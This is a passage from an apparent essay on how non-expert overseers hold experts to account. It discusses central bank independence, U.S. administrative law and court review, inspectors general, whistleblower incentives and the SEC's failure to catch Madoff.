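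Later researchers studied what happened when countries changed their laws. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work*, found that reforms reduced inflation most in countries with moderate limits on politicians' power. Where the limits were weak, governments could ignore the new law, and where they were strong, policy was already fairly good. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) found more encouraging results in 118 developing countries, where greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation. But governments that pass such laws may also have decided to fight inflation in other ways.

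Studies of political pressure avoid some of these problems, because pressure can change while the law stays the same. Thomas Drechsel estimated the effects of pressure on the Fed using records of presidents' meetings and calls with Fed officials and the history of Nixon's campaign against Burns. He found that pressure raised prices persistently and did not increase output. The estimate depends heavily on Nixon's presidency, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

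Turkey is a more extreme case. President Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The bank then cut its main rate from 19% to 14% in late 2021, while prices were rising quickly, and by October 2022 annual inflation had reached 85%. Energy prices contributed, but few other countries had inflation close to that level.

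Together, these studies are good evidence that protecting central bankers from politicians helps keep inflation down, but much weaker evidence that a country can get low inflation just by passing a law.

### How legislators use the target

A member of parliament who cannot follow the Bank of England's model can still see that inflation is 4% and the target is 2%. When the gap exceeds one percentage point in either direction, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining what went wrong, what the Bank is doing about it and how long it expects the problem to last. The governor must write again if inflation is still that far off three months later. Members of the Bank's rate-setting committee also testify to the Commons Treasury Committee, and the Fed's chair testifies to both chambers of Congress twice a year.

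Inflation is a late signal, however. A change in interest rates may take about two years to have its full effect, so today's figure partly reflects old decisions. Published forecasts help. If the bank forecasts 3% inflation in two years, a legislator can ask now why it isn't raising rates. The bank writes the forecast and might shade it to justify what it already wants to do. But the forecasts stay on the record, and if they keep missing in the same direction, outsiders will eventually notice.

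Legislators can also read how the experts argued. In 1993 members of the Fed's rate-setting committee learned that their staff had kept transcripts of its meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. Prat's model of the fund manager suggests that experts who know they are being watched may conform. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat (2018) found signs of this after 1993, but they also found that members prepared better for meetings, and judged that this mattered more. The five-year delay may have helped, because after five years readers can compare what members argued with what happened.

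### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

In May 2021 the Bank of England forecast inflation close to 2% for the following two years. By November it expected a peak of about 5% in spring 2022. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank first raised its interest rate in December 2021, and the Fed waited until March 2022, when US inflation was already almost 8%.

The accountability system made the failure impossible to hide, as intended. The governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote repeated letters, and told the Treasury Committee in May 2022 that most of the overshoot came from energy and imported goods. Critics replied that the Bank had kept monetary policy too loose for too long. Both explanations fit the inflation figure, so the figure could not show which was right. In the United States, Jerome Powell's first term as Fed chair had just ended, which gave legislators a clear chance to act on the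 result. In May 2022, with inflation above 8%, the Senate confirmed him for a second term by 80 votes to 19.

The Barro-Gordon model is not much help here because it explains why inflation might be too high year after year, whereas this was a sudden burst that mostly faded within two years. The burst looks more like the result of a series of shocks, or of a failure to recognise how long they would last. Rogoff's strict banker might have raised rates sooner, but would also have accepted a larger fall in output.

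In 2023 the Bank's governing board asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and outside forecasters in Britain had done about as badly. He also found that the Bank's software was badly out of date and that its main economic model had serious weaknesses, which staff tried to make up for with improvised adjustments. He recommended that the Bank modernise both and publish alternative scenarios to show how it might respond if its main forecast was wrong.

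Legislators had known for two years that the forecasts were inaccurate, but it took Bernanke, a fellow central banker with access to the Bank's staff and models, to explain why. His comparison with other forecasters is a sensible way to allow for bad luck, since the same energy shock hit them all, but it cannot detect a mistake they all shared. A House of Lords committee had suggested in 2023 that central bankers thought too much alike, and if so, matching the average was a weak defence. Bernanke's task also did not include judging whether the Bank should have raised rates earlier, which is the question a legislator would most like answered.

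### Powers without a yardstick

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that expertise alone does not justify independence, because politicians can get expert advice while keeping the decision. His conditions for giving an agency independence include these:

- Legislators can state the goal clearly enough to monitor it.
- The public's preferences about the goal are fairly stable.
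- Politicians would have trouble sticking to the policy themselves.
- The agency's tools are likely to work, and a community of outside experts can debate how it uses them.
- The agency does not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.

Setting interest rates to control inflation meets these conditions reasonably well, although higher rates hurt borrowers and help savers. Central banks have since taken on work that meets the conditions less well. Between 2009 and 2021 the Bank of England bought £895 billion of bonds, almost all of them government debt, to push down long-term interest rates. The stated aim was still 2% inflation, but nobody can observe what inflation would have been without the purchases, and estimates vary widely.

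Outside experts on this subject are also less independent than they may appear. Brian Fabo and colleagues (2021) compared 54 studies of bond purchases and found that central banks' own researchers reported larger effects on output and inflation than academics did. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output also tended to have better careers afterwards. That does not prove bias, because central banks may promote people who do good work on a subject they care about, but a legislator would be wise to ask who wrote the estimate. The Treasury had also agreed to cover any losses on the purchases, and when interest rates rose it had to pay the Bank tens of billions of pounds.

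Financial stability is even harder to judge, since a decade without a crisis may reflect good policy or luck. In September 2022 a sudden fall in the price of government bonds threatened British pension funds. The Bank of England bought £19 billion of bonds to stop the fall, even though it was raising interest rates to fight inflation and preparing to sell bonds. The purchases may well have prevented a crisis, but MPs had no target to judge them by.

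Tucker would let central banks do all of this, but he would have elected politicians decide beforehand which assets a central bank may buy and who bears the losses. Politicians would also set a standard for how severe a shock the financial system should withstand, which would give the central bank a goal that legislators could monitor. Writing such a standard would take expertise, though, and a legislature that relied on the central bank to draft it would be letting the bank set the standard for judging its own performance.

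### Trump v. Cook and Trump v. Slaughter

An independent central bank also needs an overseer who keeps the promise not to interfere. In August 2025, after repeatedly demanding lower interest rates, President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors. He cited an allegation that she had claimed two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies fraud. The law allows a president to fire a governor only "for cause", and no president had tried to do so in the Fed's 111-year history.

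On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because the president had not given her proper notice of the charges or a chance to answer them. Chief Justice Roberts also rejected the government's argument that courts cannot review a president's reasons. He reasoned that if any alleged misstep were enough for removal, governors would know that a president could find a pretext, and this would weigh on them as they decided how to vote. The Court set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. It did not decide whether the allegation against Cook was true or would be enough to remove her.

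On the same day, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, for any reason. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies in the same way. Congress can still create expert agencies, but it probably can't promise their leaders the protection from dismissal that Fed governors have.

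The Court based the Fed's exemption on history, comparing the Fed to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, which were largely free of presidential control. Neither bank had an inflation target, and an agency whose success was as easy to measure as the Fed's, but which had no such predecessor, could not use this argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes Justice Barrett's dissent as warning of "serious tension" between the two rulings. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

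The Fed also supervises banks and writes rules for them, which looks much like the work that led the trade commissioners to lose their protection. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that the Court left open how much of this power the Fed can hold while its governors remain protected. In the United States, there may therefore also be a legal reason for Tucker's caution about giving central banks extra work. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia, told the Associated Press that the Fed's independence was now less robust because it stood alone (Rugaber, 2026).

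The ruling let Trump try again with a proper procedure. In October he set up a three-member committee to investigate Cook, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). All three members are his appointees, including Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser. In November both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks firing* (2026).

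Cook has refused to attend the committee's 14 December hearing, according to EconoTimes' *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing in White House Removal Inquiry* (2026). ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that her lawyer calls the panel a façade for a decision the president has already made, and that the committee warns it may hold her absence against her. The charges concern her mortgages, but Cook argues that Trump's real aim is to force the Fed to cut interest rates.

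## Can overseers check procedure when they cannot check substance?

Procedural oversight means judging whether officials followed required steps and gave reasons, without judging the substance of their decisions. When the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook stay at the Federal Reserve, for example, it objected to how the president had tried to remove her. Judges could assess that without investigating her mortgages.

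American courts rely heavily on checking procedure when they supervise expert agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule must normally publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone, consider them and explain its final choice. People whom the rule harms can then ask a court to set it aside.

### Procedure as political control

Lawyers usually defend procedural requirements as fair to the people affected. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) argues that politicians also use them to control agencies, because correcting an agency after it has acted is so hard.

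In a simplified version of their example, the House wants to allow 0.2 grams of lead in a gallon of petrol, the Senate 0.5 and the president 0.8. They pass a law meant to produce a limit of 0.5, but the agency sets it at 0.7. Everyone can see what the agency has done, but the president prefers 0.7 to 0.5 and will veto any bill that restores 0.5. If the agency had chosen 0.3, the House would have blocked the correction. The agency can therefore pick any limit between 0.2 and 0.8 without being overruled.

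Politicians therefore need to act before the agency does. They could write the limit into the law, but only if they knew what it should be. If that depends on science that they don't understand or that keeps changing, they can still control how the agency decides. Notices, hearings and written records make an agency move slowly and in public. This allows fire-alarm oversight before a decision, because the groups affected have time to object while the old policy is still in force.

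Procedures also determine who bears the burden of proof. In the United States of the 1980s, a company had to prove a drug safe before selling it, but a regulator had to prove most chemicals dangerous before banning them. The rule for chemicals favoured manufacturers when the evidence was unclear. Legislators can "stack the deck" this way for the groups they want to help, without knowing the right decision in any particular case.

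Some evidence goes against this theory. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined comments on a reform of the fees paid to doctors by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Neal Woods surveyed state administrators and found that elected officials seemed to have less influence over rules when agencies had to analyse the rules' costs, benefits or risks. The analysis may have given experts a technical defence against politicians, but the survey measured only administrators' perceptions.

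### Bazelon and Leventhal

Courts enforce these procedures, and few judges are scientists. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages. The law let it restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Manufacturers sued in the federal appeals court in Washington, where two of the three judges who first heard the case weighed the medical evidence themselves and voted to strike down the rule. The full court reversed them 5–4 in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976).

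The opinions, which Justia reproduces, examine the science in detail. In one experiment, prisoners breathed air with a high lead content for 18 weeks, and the lead in their blood almost doubled. But a study of 1,935 people in seven cities found elevated levels in at most three. The majority accepted comparisons between neighbourhoods of the same metropolitan area, assuming that people there ate roughly similar amounts of lead. The dissenters asked how anyone could assume that of Harlem and Scarsdale, a rich New York suburb.

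Chief Judge David Bazelon voted to uphold the rule but thought judges should stay out of scientific disputes. He called scientific review by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable, because judges on either side could make simplistic arguments sound plausible. He wanted judges instead to ensure that an agency disclosed its evidence, heard criticism and explained its decision, so that scientists and the public could examine it. He complained that the EPA's record did not clearly show which steps the agency had followed.

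Judge Harold Leventhal, who also voted for the rule, replied that Bazelon was proposing to give up, and wrote, "Better no judicial review at all than a charade". He argued that Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would prevent irrational uses of them. Judges already learned technical background for patent cases, he said, and here they needed only enough to tell whether the agency's reasoning made sense. They should uphold a rational decision even if they would have made a different one.

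Bazelon's approach depends on outside scientists who will read the record and on somebody with the power to act on what they find. Leventhal's depends on judges learning enough, and in this case nine judges with the same evidence split almost evenly. Joseph Annest and colleagues later reported that Americans' average blood lead level fell 37% between 1976 and 1980, roughly tracking the use of lead in petrol. That supports the EPA's rule, but it doesn't prove that the majority read the 1973 evidence better, since people tend to give too much credit to decisions that turn out well.

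### From *Vermont Yankee* to *Loper Bright*

The U.S. Supreme Court soon ruled against Bazelon's approach. His court had rejected a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear waste, largely because opponents had not been able to question the regulator's experts. *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978) reversed that decision, unanimously according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978). The justices held that courts may not normally demand more procedure than Congress has required. They reasoned that agencies would otherwise hold something like a full trial before every rule, and that more procedure would not necessarily produce better evidence.

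The lower court had also wanted an expert committee to explain its report on a reactor's safety in terms a layperson could understand. The justices rejected this too. They thought the committee's main job was to give technical advice, and pointed out that no member of the public had asked for a clearer version.

But courts could still ask whether the record justified the rule. Leventhal had developed "hard look" review to do this, as his later colleague Patricia Wald recounts in *Thirty Years of Administrative Law in the D.C. Circuit*. Judges check whether the agency considered everything the law made relevant and answered the significant objections.

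The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had dropped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could detach. The Court did not need to understand crash engineering to find that the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

Hard look review is best at finding gaps that a generalist can see. Wald's court reversed or sent back about 22% of the agency decisions it reviewed, more often for poor explanation than for lack of evidence. In one year it considered 36 major rules and upheld 19 completely. Of the other 17, it faulted the agency's reading of the law in seven, its explanation in six and its handling of public comments in four.

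Judges have changed their position on who decides what a law means. *Chevron* (1984) required them to accept any reasonable agency interpretation of an unclear law. During the deliberations, Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted, "when I get so confused, I go with the agency" (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now find the best interpretation of a statute themselves, even on technical matters. They can learn from the parties' arguments and may find the agency's experience persuasive, but they need not follow the agency's interpretation. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that some of these questions are really scientific, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein.

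Like Leventhal, the majority trusts judges to learn what they need, but only when interpreting laws. Courts still defer to an agency on facts and policy if it has reasoned properly. A judge reviewing the EPA's evidence on lead today would still look mainly for gaps in the agency's reasoning.

Caputo argues that procedure became so important because generalists can assess it. Judges in the early twentieth century could check whether a regulator had held a hearing and relied on evidence, even though they could not tell whether a railway freight rate was right. As government took on harder technical problems, courts and Congress demanded more records, reasons and disclosure. Caputo concedes that politics also shaped this history, and that courts could make agencies give reasons but could not ensure the reasons were good.

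### More paper than anyone can read

The procedural demands on agencies have grown. In 1971 the EPA explained all its national air quality standards on one page of the government's official journal, but in 1987 it needed 36 pages for a single standard. By Caputo's account, the EPA's 2024 change to one number in the standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation.

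Some of the extra pages may reflect better science. But critics argue that fear of the courts has made agencies reluctant to issue rules at all. After regulating only 24 toxic substances since 1971, the US workplace safety agency tried to set limits for 428 at once. In 1992 an appeals court threw out the limits because the agency had not made a separate scientific case for each substance. Wald doubts there is much evidence for the critics' claim beyond anecdotes like this one.

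In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner objects that companies can use these procedures to overwhelm their overseers with information. An agency must answer every significant comment, and a company can usually raise an objection in court only if somebody raised it with the agency first. Companies therefore have good reason to submit every objection they can, in great technical detail. The agency dares not ignore any of these objections, and groups with fewer experts eventually stop trying to keep up. Unlike the bank in Hakenes and Schnabel's model, which looks for an argument too hard for the regulator, a company using this tactic could win with easy arguments if it submitted enough of them.

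Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011) studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Industry submitted more than 80% of the comments. Public interest groups submitted about 4%, and did not comment on roughly half of the rules. These figures suggest that few outsiders were in a position to raise the alarm on the public's behalf, though they don't prove that companies meant to overwhelm anyone.

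Caputo hopes AI will let courts and legislators search huge records with little effort. But companies could use the same tools to write longer comments, so it is hard to predict who would gain.

Agencies may also put more effort into the record and less into the decision. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, model a court that can only accept or reject a rule and sees only part of the agency's work. For example, the court might see the agency's replies to comments but not the informal analysis behind them.

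To simplify their model, suppose that *a* units of either visible or hidden work add 2√*a* to the rule's quality, and that the agency values a point of quality as much as a unit of work. Left alone, the agency does one unit of each kind and produces a rule of quality 4. If the court insists on 6, the agency does four units of visible work but still only one of hidden work, because the court can't tell whether it did more. The rule is better, but it took five units of work, and an even split would have reached the same quality with 4.5.

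In this model, making the overseer more expert helps, but forcing the agency to disclose more does not, because an agency that wants approval already has reason to show its work. This result favours Leventhal's view that judges should learn the subject.

### Does having to explain a decision improve it?

Checking procedure could still be useful if officials think harder when they know they will have to explain themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of the experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people were most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it. Those who had already made up their minds mostly looked for arguments in their own defence. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about how people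 decided than about the result. People also had to be unsure what the audience thought, since otherwise they tended to adopt its opinion.

In one such experiment, by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992), students played managers at a beer company who had backed a product that then did badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they made decisions put less new money into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on results.

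Rulemaking often fails to meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. An agency has usually formed an opinion by the time it publishes a proposal, and its lawyers know roughly what judges want to read. A judge without scientific training is also not a well-informed audience for a study of blood lead.

Later experiments found that holding people accountable for process is not always better than holding them accountable for outcomes. Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) asked people to make predictions from several clues. Process accountability led to better judgements when each clue contributed to the answer independently. It had no such advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another, as when two symptoms are harmless separately but dangerous together. Having to explain a judgement seems to encourage step-by-step analysis, which works less well for such problems.

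Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. They held some accountable for their reasoning, some for their accuracy, some for both and some for neither. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for reasoning shared their knowledge in ways more useful to others. Accountability for both gave some of each benefit.

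This supports judging experts by results when results come quickly and often, as they did in the tournament. It is little help with nuclear waste, where an overseer may have only the experts' reasoning to judge.

### Reasons written for the record

The reasons that officials give may not be their real ones. After the EPA first proposed its limits on lead, Merlin DuVal, an assistant secretary at the federal health department, wrote that the agency had made its decision for reasons unrelated to public health. He said its staff now wanted to know whether a health hazard "could be invoked" to speed things up. DuVal thought the medical evidence was weak, and he may have been unfair to the EPA. But the agency then produced two more versions of its health paper, and the full court upheld the rule on the basis of the third. If DuVal was right, the procedure made the EPA find better evidence for its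 decision but did not reveal the real reasons for it.

Courts normally judge a decision by the reasons officials gave at the time. This stops government lawyers from inventing better reasons after somebody sues, but an official can still invent them before announcing the decision.

In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US commerce secretary, decided to add a citizenship question to the next census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the evidence before Ross could justify his choice, but it sent the decision back because his stated reason seemed "contrived". Emails and testimony showed that he had wanted the question since taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. Much of this evidence came from outside the official record, and courts let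 challengers search there only if there are strong signs of bad faith. If Ross and his staff had been more careful about what they put in writing, he would probably have won.

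## Can inspectors general and whistleblowers stand in for expertise?

The emails that undercut Wilbur Ross's explanation for the census question became public only because somebody sued. An inspector general could have asked for them without going to court, and a member of Ross's staff might already have had copies. An inspector general is an auditor and investigator who works inside an agency, has protected access to its records, and also reports outside it. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing to someone who can act on it.

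Suppose a legislator suspects that a department is paying for repairs nobody has done. She doesn't have the invoices, the time to read them or the training to spot a false one. An inspector general's office has all three, but a large department pays millions of invoices, so its auditors need to know where to look. An engineer on the repair team already knows which repairs nobody did, and she understands why it matters.

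### The Inspector General Act

Many US agencies once had internal auditors who worked for the officials they audited. After congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, Congress gave that department an independent inspector general in 1976. The Inspector General Act of 1978 set up 12 such offices. By July 2026 there were 70, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The president appoints half the inspectors general, with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the rest. The law requires the president and agency heads to choose people for their integrity and ability, regardless of political affiliation.

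An inspector general may examine any of the agency's programmes, including work by contractors and grant recipients. The head of the agency cannot stop an inquiry, except in some national security cases. Inspectors general hire their own staff, have a right to see the agency's records and can compel companies to hand over documents. They also take complaints from employees, whose identities they must protect.

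Inspectors general carry out audits, inspections and investigations. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for example, the inspector general has audited how long veterans waited for care across a region, inspected access to care in Alaska, and investigated staff accused of manipulating waiting times at one medical centre.

Inspectors general report to both the agency's head and Congress. They summarise their work twice a year, and the agency's head must send the summary to Congress within 30 days. The limit is seven days for a report of a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem. The head may add comments but cannot change the report.

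Inspectors general have a right to see records, but they can't enforce it against federal agencies with subpoenas. If a department withholds a file, they can do little except complain to its head and to Congress. They can't order an agency to change anything, and most can examine only one agency. Congress has sometimes created a special inspector general to follow a programme across several agencies, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, but none was operating in 2026.

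The title of inspector general doesn't guarantee much training, either. Ryan Sweazey, who was inspector general of a US Air Force wing from 2013 to 2016, told The War Horse, a news site about the military, that he had received three days of training. The armed forces have their own inspectors general, who work under different rules from those in the 1978 Act.

### What the offices produce

In fiscal year 2024, inspectors general issued 2,042 audit, inspection and evaluation reports. Their investigations led to 3,675 criminal prosecutions and 1,015 civil actions, according to *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* (Dorgelo, Romig and colleagues, 2025). The Partnership for Public Service's *President Trump's firing of inspectors general threatens government accountability and efficiency* credits them with saving the government over $70 billion that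 year.

It is hard to know how much of this money the government really saved. The offices' regular reports include "potential" savings from recommendations that agencies have not yet carried out. Suppose auditors find $10 million of payments without receipts and count all of it as a potential saving. If the agency later finds receipts for $8 million, and the contractor who received the rest has gone bankrupt, the government recovers nothing. But the total also leaves out fraud that people never attempted because they feared an audit.

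The number of prosecutions is a firmer measure, but it depends on the amount of crime as well as the investigators' skill. An office that wants a high number also has a reason to prefer simple cases.

Inspectors general mostly look for waste, fraud and breaches of the law. Questioning the merits of an agency's policy goals is not part of their job, as Dorgelo and colleagues point out. The Federal Reserve's inspector general can check whether officials followed the rules on trading shares, but is not there to decide whether they should have raised interest rates in 2021. Some audits do assess whether a programme works, but the political scientist Paul Light complained in *Monitoring Government* (1993) that the offices concentrated on catching rule-breakers and gave too little attention to whether agencies had the people and systems to do their jobs.

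Inspectors general may also learn a technical subject only after something has gone wrong. The Transportation Department's inspector general explained how key FAA engineers had missed the change to Boeing's MCAS software, but did so almost two years after the second crash.

### Who exposes fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees exposed 17% of the cases, the companies' auditors exposed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, exposed 7%. Journalists and industry-specific regulators each exposed 13%.

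Employees knew the facts but had strong reasons to keep quiet. Of the cases in which an employee's name became public, 82% involved claims that the employee had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study covers only exposed frauds, and in a 2024 paper the same economists estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected.

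The health care rewards come from the False Claims Act, an 1863 law that Congress strengthened in 1986. A person who knows that a company has cheated the government can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In fiscal year 2024, settlements and judgments under the Act came to more than $2.9 billion, including over $2.4 billion in cases that whistleblowers started.

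Under a law passed in 2010, the SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in successful cases worth more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. It received almost 25,000 tips that year, but two people sent over 14,000 of them. Rewards encourage people to report weak suspicions as well as strong ones, and someone has to sort them.

These rewards depend on fines or recovered money. They would not have helped an analyst who doubted the intelligence about Iraq's weapons, because no money had been stolen.

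### Retaliation

US law forbids federal agencies and many companies to punish whistleblowers, but few people who complain of retaliation win. The War Horse, citing a 2020 Congressional Research Service report, puts the success rate at 2.4%. In the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on company accounts, only 3.6% of corporate whistleblowers who sought its protection won at the first stage (Richard Moberly, 2007). The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists six retaliation cases that ended between October 2025 and March 2026, one of which investigators partly upheld.

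Shannon Bencs, a naval officer, managed fuel at a storage site in Hawaii. She reported leaks into Pearl Harbor and an out-of-service fire suppression system. In 2021 fuel from the site contaminated the drinking water of tens of thousands of service members and their families. Bencs complained that her superiors had retaliated against her, and waited almost four years for draft findings from the Defense Department's inspector general. In the draft, the inspector general accepted that her commanding officer had a motive to retaliate, but found no link between her warnings and her poor performance reviews.

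Low success rates do not measure how common retaliation is. Some complaints are surely unfounded, and some employers settle before a ruling. Moberly found that many employees lost on points of law, such as missing a deadline, before anyone weighed the evidence. It is also hard to prove why a manager wrote a bad review. Still, an employee deciding whether to speak up has little reason to count on legal protection.

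### How much does one report prove?

An overseer who cannot follow the work has to decide how seriously to take a complaint about it. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 government programmes are unlawful. Insiders report 60% of the unlawful ones, but they also report 5% of the lawful ones, because they misunderstand the rules or bear a grudge. That makes 60 correct reports and 495 false ones, so only about 11% of the reports are correct.

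The report is still useful, because it raises the chance that the programme is unlawful from 1% to about 11%. Insiders are 12 times as likely to report an unlawful programme as a lawful one, so a report multiplies the odds by 12, from 1:99 to 12:99. If a second insider independently reaches the same conclusion, the odds rise to 144:99, a probability of about 59%. But if the second insider simply repeats what the first one told her, and would have done so whether or not it was true, the odds stay at 12:99.

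Real cases are often somewhere in between. The fourth row of the table assumes a 50% chance that the second insider is just repeating the first.

| What the overseer has received | Chance that the programme is unlawful |
|---|---|
| No information about reports | 1% |
| One report | 11% |
| A second report that repeats the first | 11% |
| A second report that may repeat the first | 16% |
| Two independent reports | 59% |
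| Three independent reports | 95% |

An overseer should therefore find out how each complainant knows what they allege before counting the complaints. Doing so takes no technical training, but two insiders who have never met can still misunderstand the law in the same way.

An investigation can also improve the odds. Suppose an auditor recognises 90% of unlawful programmes and wrongly condemns 10% of lawful ones. If she confirms a single report, the chance that the report is right rises from 11% to about 52%. If she understood nothing about the work and her conclusions were no better than a coin toss, the chance would stay at 11%.

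Retaliation can make reports less reliable as well as rarer. If fear cuts the reporting of unlawful programmes from 60% to 20%, but people with grudges keep reporting at the same rate, the overseer receives 515 reports instead of 555, and only about 4% of the 515 are right. Nobody knows the true percentages for any real agency, so the example only shows how they interact.

### The Madoff case

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, using some investors' deposits to pay others who wanted their money back. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' accounts supposedly held about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. The SEC had received warnings since 1992.

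Harry Markopolos, who worked for a rival investment firm in Boston, sent the SEC the most detailed warnings about Madoff. His employer had asked him to match Madoff's results, and within hours he concluded that they were impossible. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and to limit his losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. Markopolos calculated that Madoff would have needed more options than existed. Madoff also reported losses in only about 4% of months, although the share prices he depended on fell far more often. Markopolos sent versions of his analysis in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud*, listed about 30 warning signs.

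Ed Manion, an SEC staff member in Boston who had worked in the investment business, took the analysis seriously, but the New York office, which handled the case, did not. H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, reported in 2009 that the New York investigators were inexperienced and had failed to appreciate what Markopolos was telling them. They also gave his claims less weight because he neither worked for Madoff nor invested with him. They concentrated on whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser, and let the case lapse after he registered.

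Kotz counted six substantial complaints about Madoff, treating Markopolos's three versions as one. They seem to have come from different people. In the example above, three independent reports would make wrongdoing about 95% likely, but the SEC did not consider the complaints together. Two of its teams were examining Madoff's firm at the same time and didn't know about each other until Madoff told them.

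The investigators could have exposed Madoff without understanding options. A central depository in New York records which firms hold which shares, and in 2006 Madoff gave the investigators his account number there. He later told Kotz that he had expected them to call the depository the following Monday and catch him. They never checked the account. Kotz's office did, and found that it held less than $18 million of large-company shares at the end of January 2005, when Madoff had claimed to hold about $2.5 billion.

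An experienced investigator would probably have known to make that check, so lack of skill was a large part of the failure, but not all of it. SEC examiners drafted a letter asking another regulator for Madoff's trading records but never sent it because they thought the reply would take too long to review.

Congress created the SEC's reward programme partly in response to this case. Rewards bring in more tips, but the SEC already had enough tips about Madoff and needed more people like Manion, who could recognise a good one. Kotz's office, with help from outside consultants, took less than a year to work out what had gone wrong, but did so only after Madoff had confessed.

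### The dismissals since January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. According to Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, they received identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". A president may remove an inspector general, but the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons for each removal, and Trump gave neither.

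Inspectors general normally stay on when a new president takes office. The main exception was in 1981, when Ronald Reagan dismissed 15 permanent and acting inspectors general. Congress did not yet require advance notice of such dismissals. Reagan renominated five after both parties objected.

Trump called the dismissals "a very common thing to do" and said of the inspectors general, "They're not my people." But the Partnership for Public Service counted 17 he had dismissed by October 2025, including six he had appointed in his first term. Pasternak puts the total at 21 by early 2026.

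Some later removals look more like punishment for particular reports. In February 2025 the inspector general of USAID, the foreign aid agency, warned that staff cuts had damaged controls over $8.2 billion of humanitarian aid, and Trump dismissed him the next day. In May René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Education Department, told Congress that the department was withholding documents, and she lost the acting role less than two weeks later. Dorgelo and colleagues also note that the inspector general for Homeland Security kept his job, although a panel of his peers had found in 2024 that he had abused his authority. But in 2026 he told Congress that his department had systematically obstructed his office's work.

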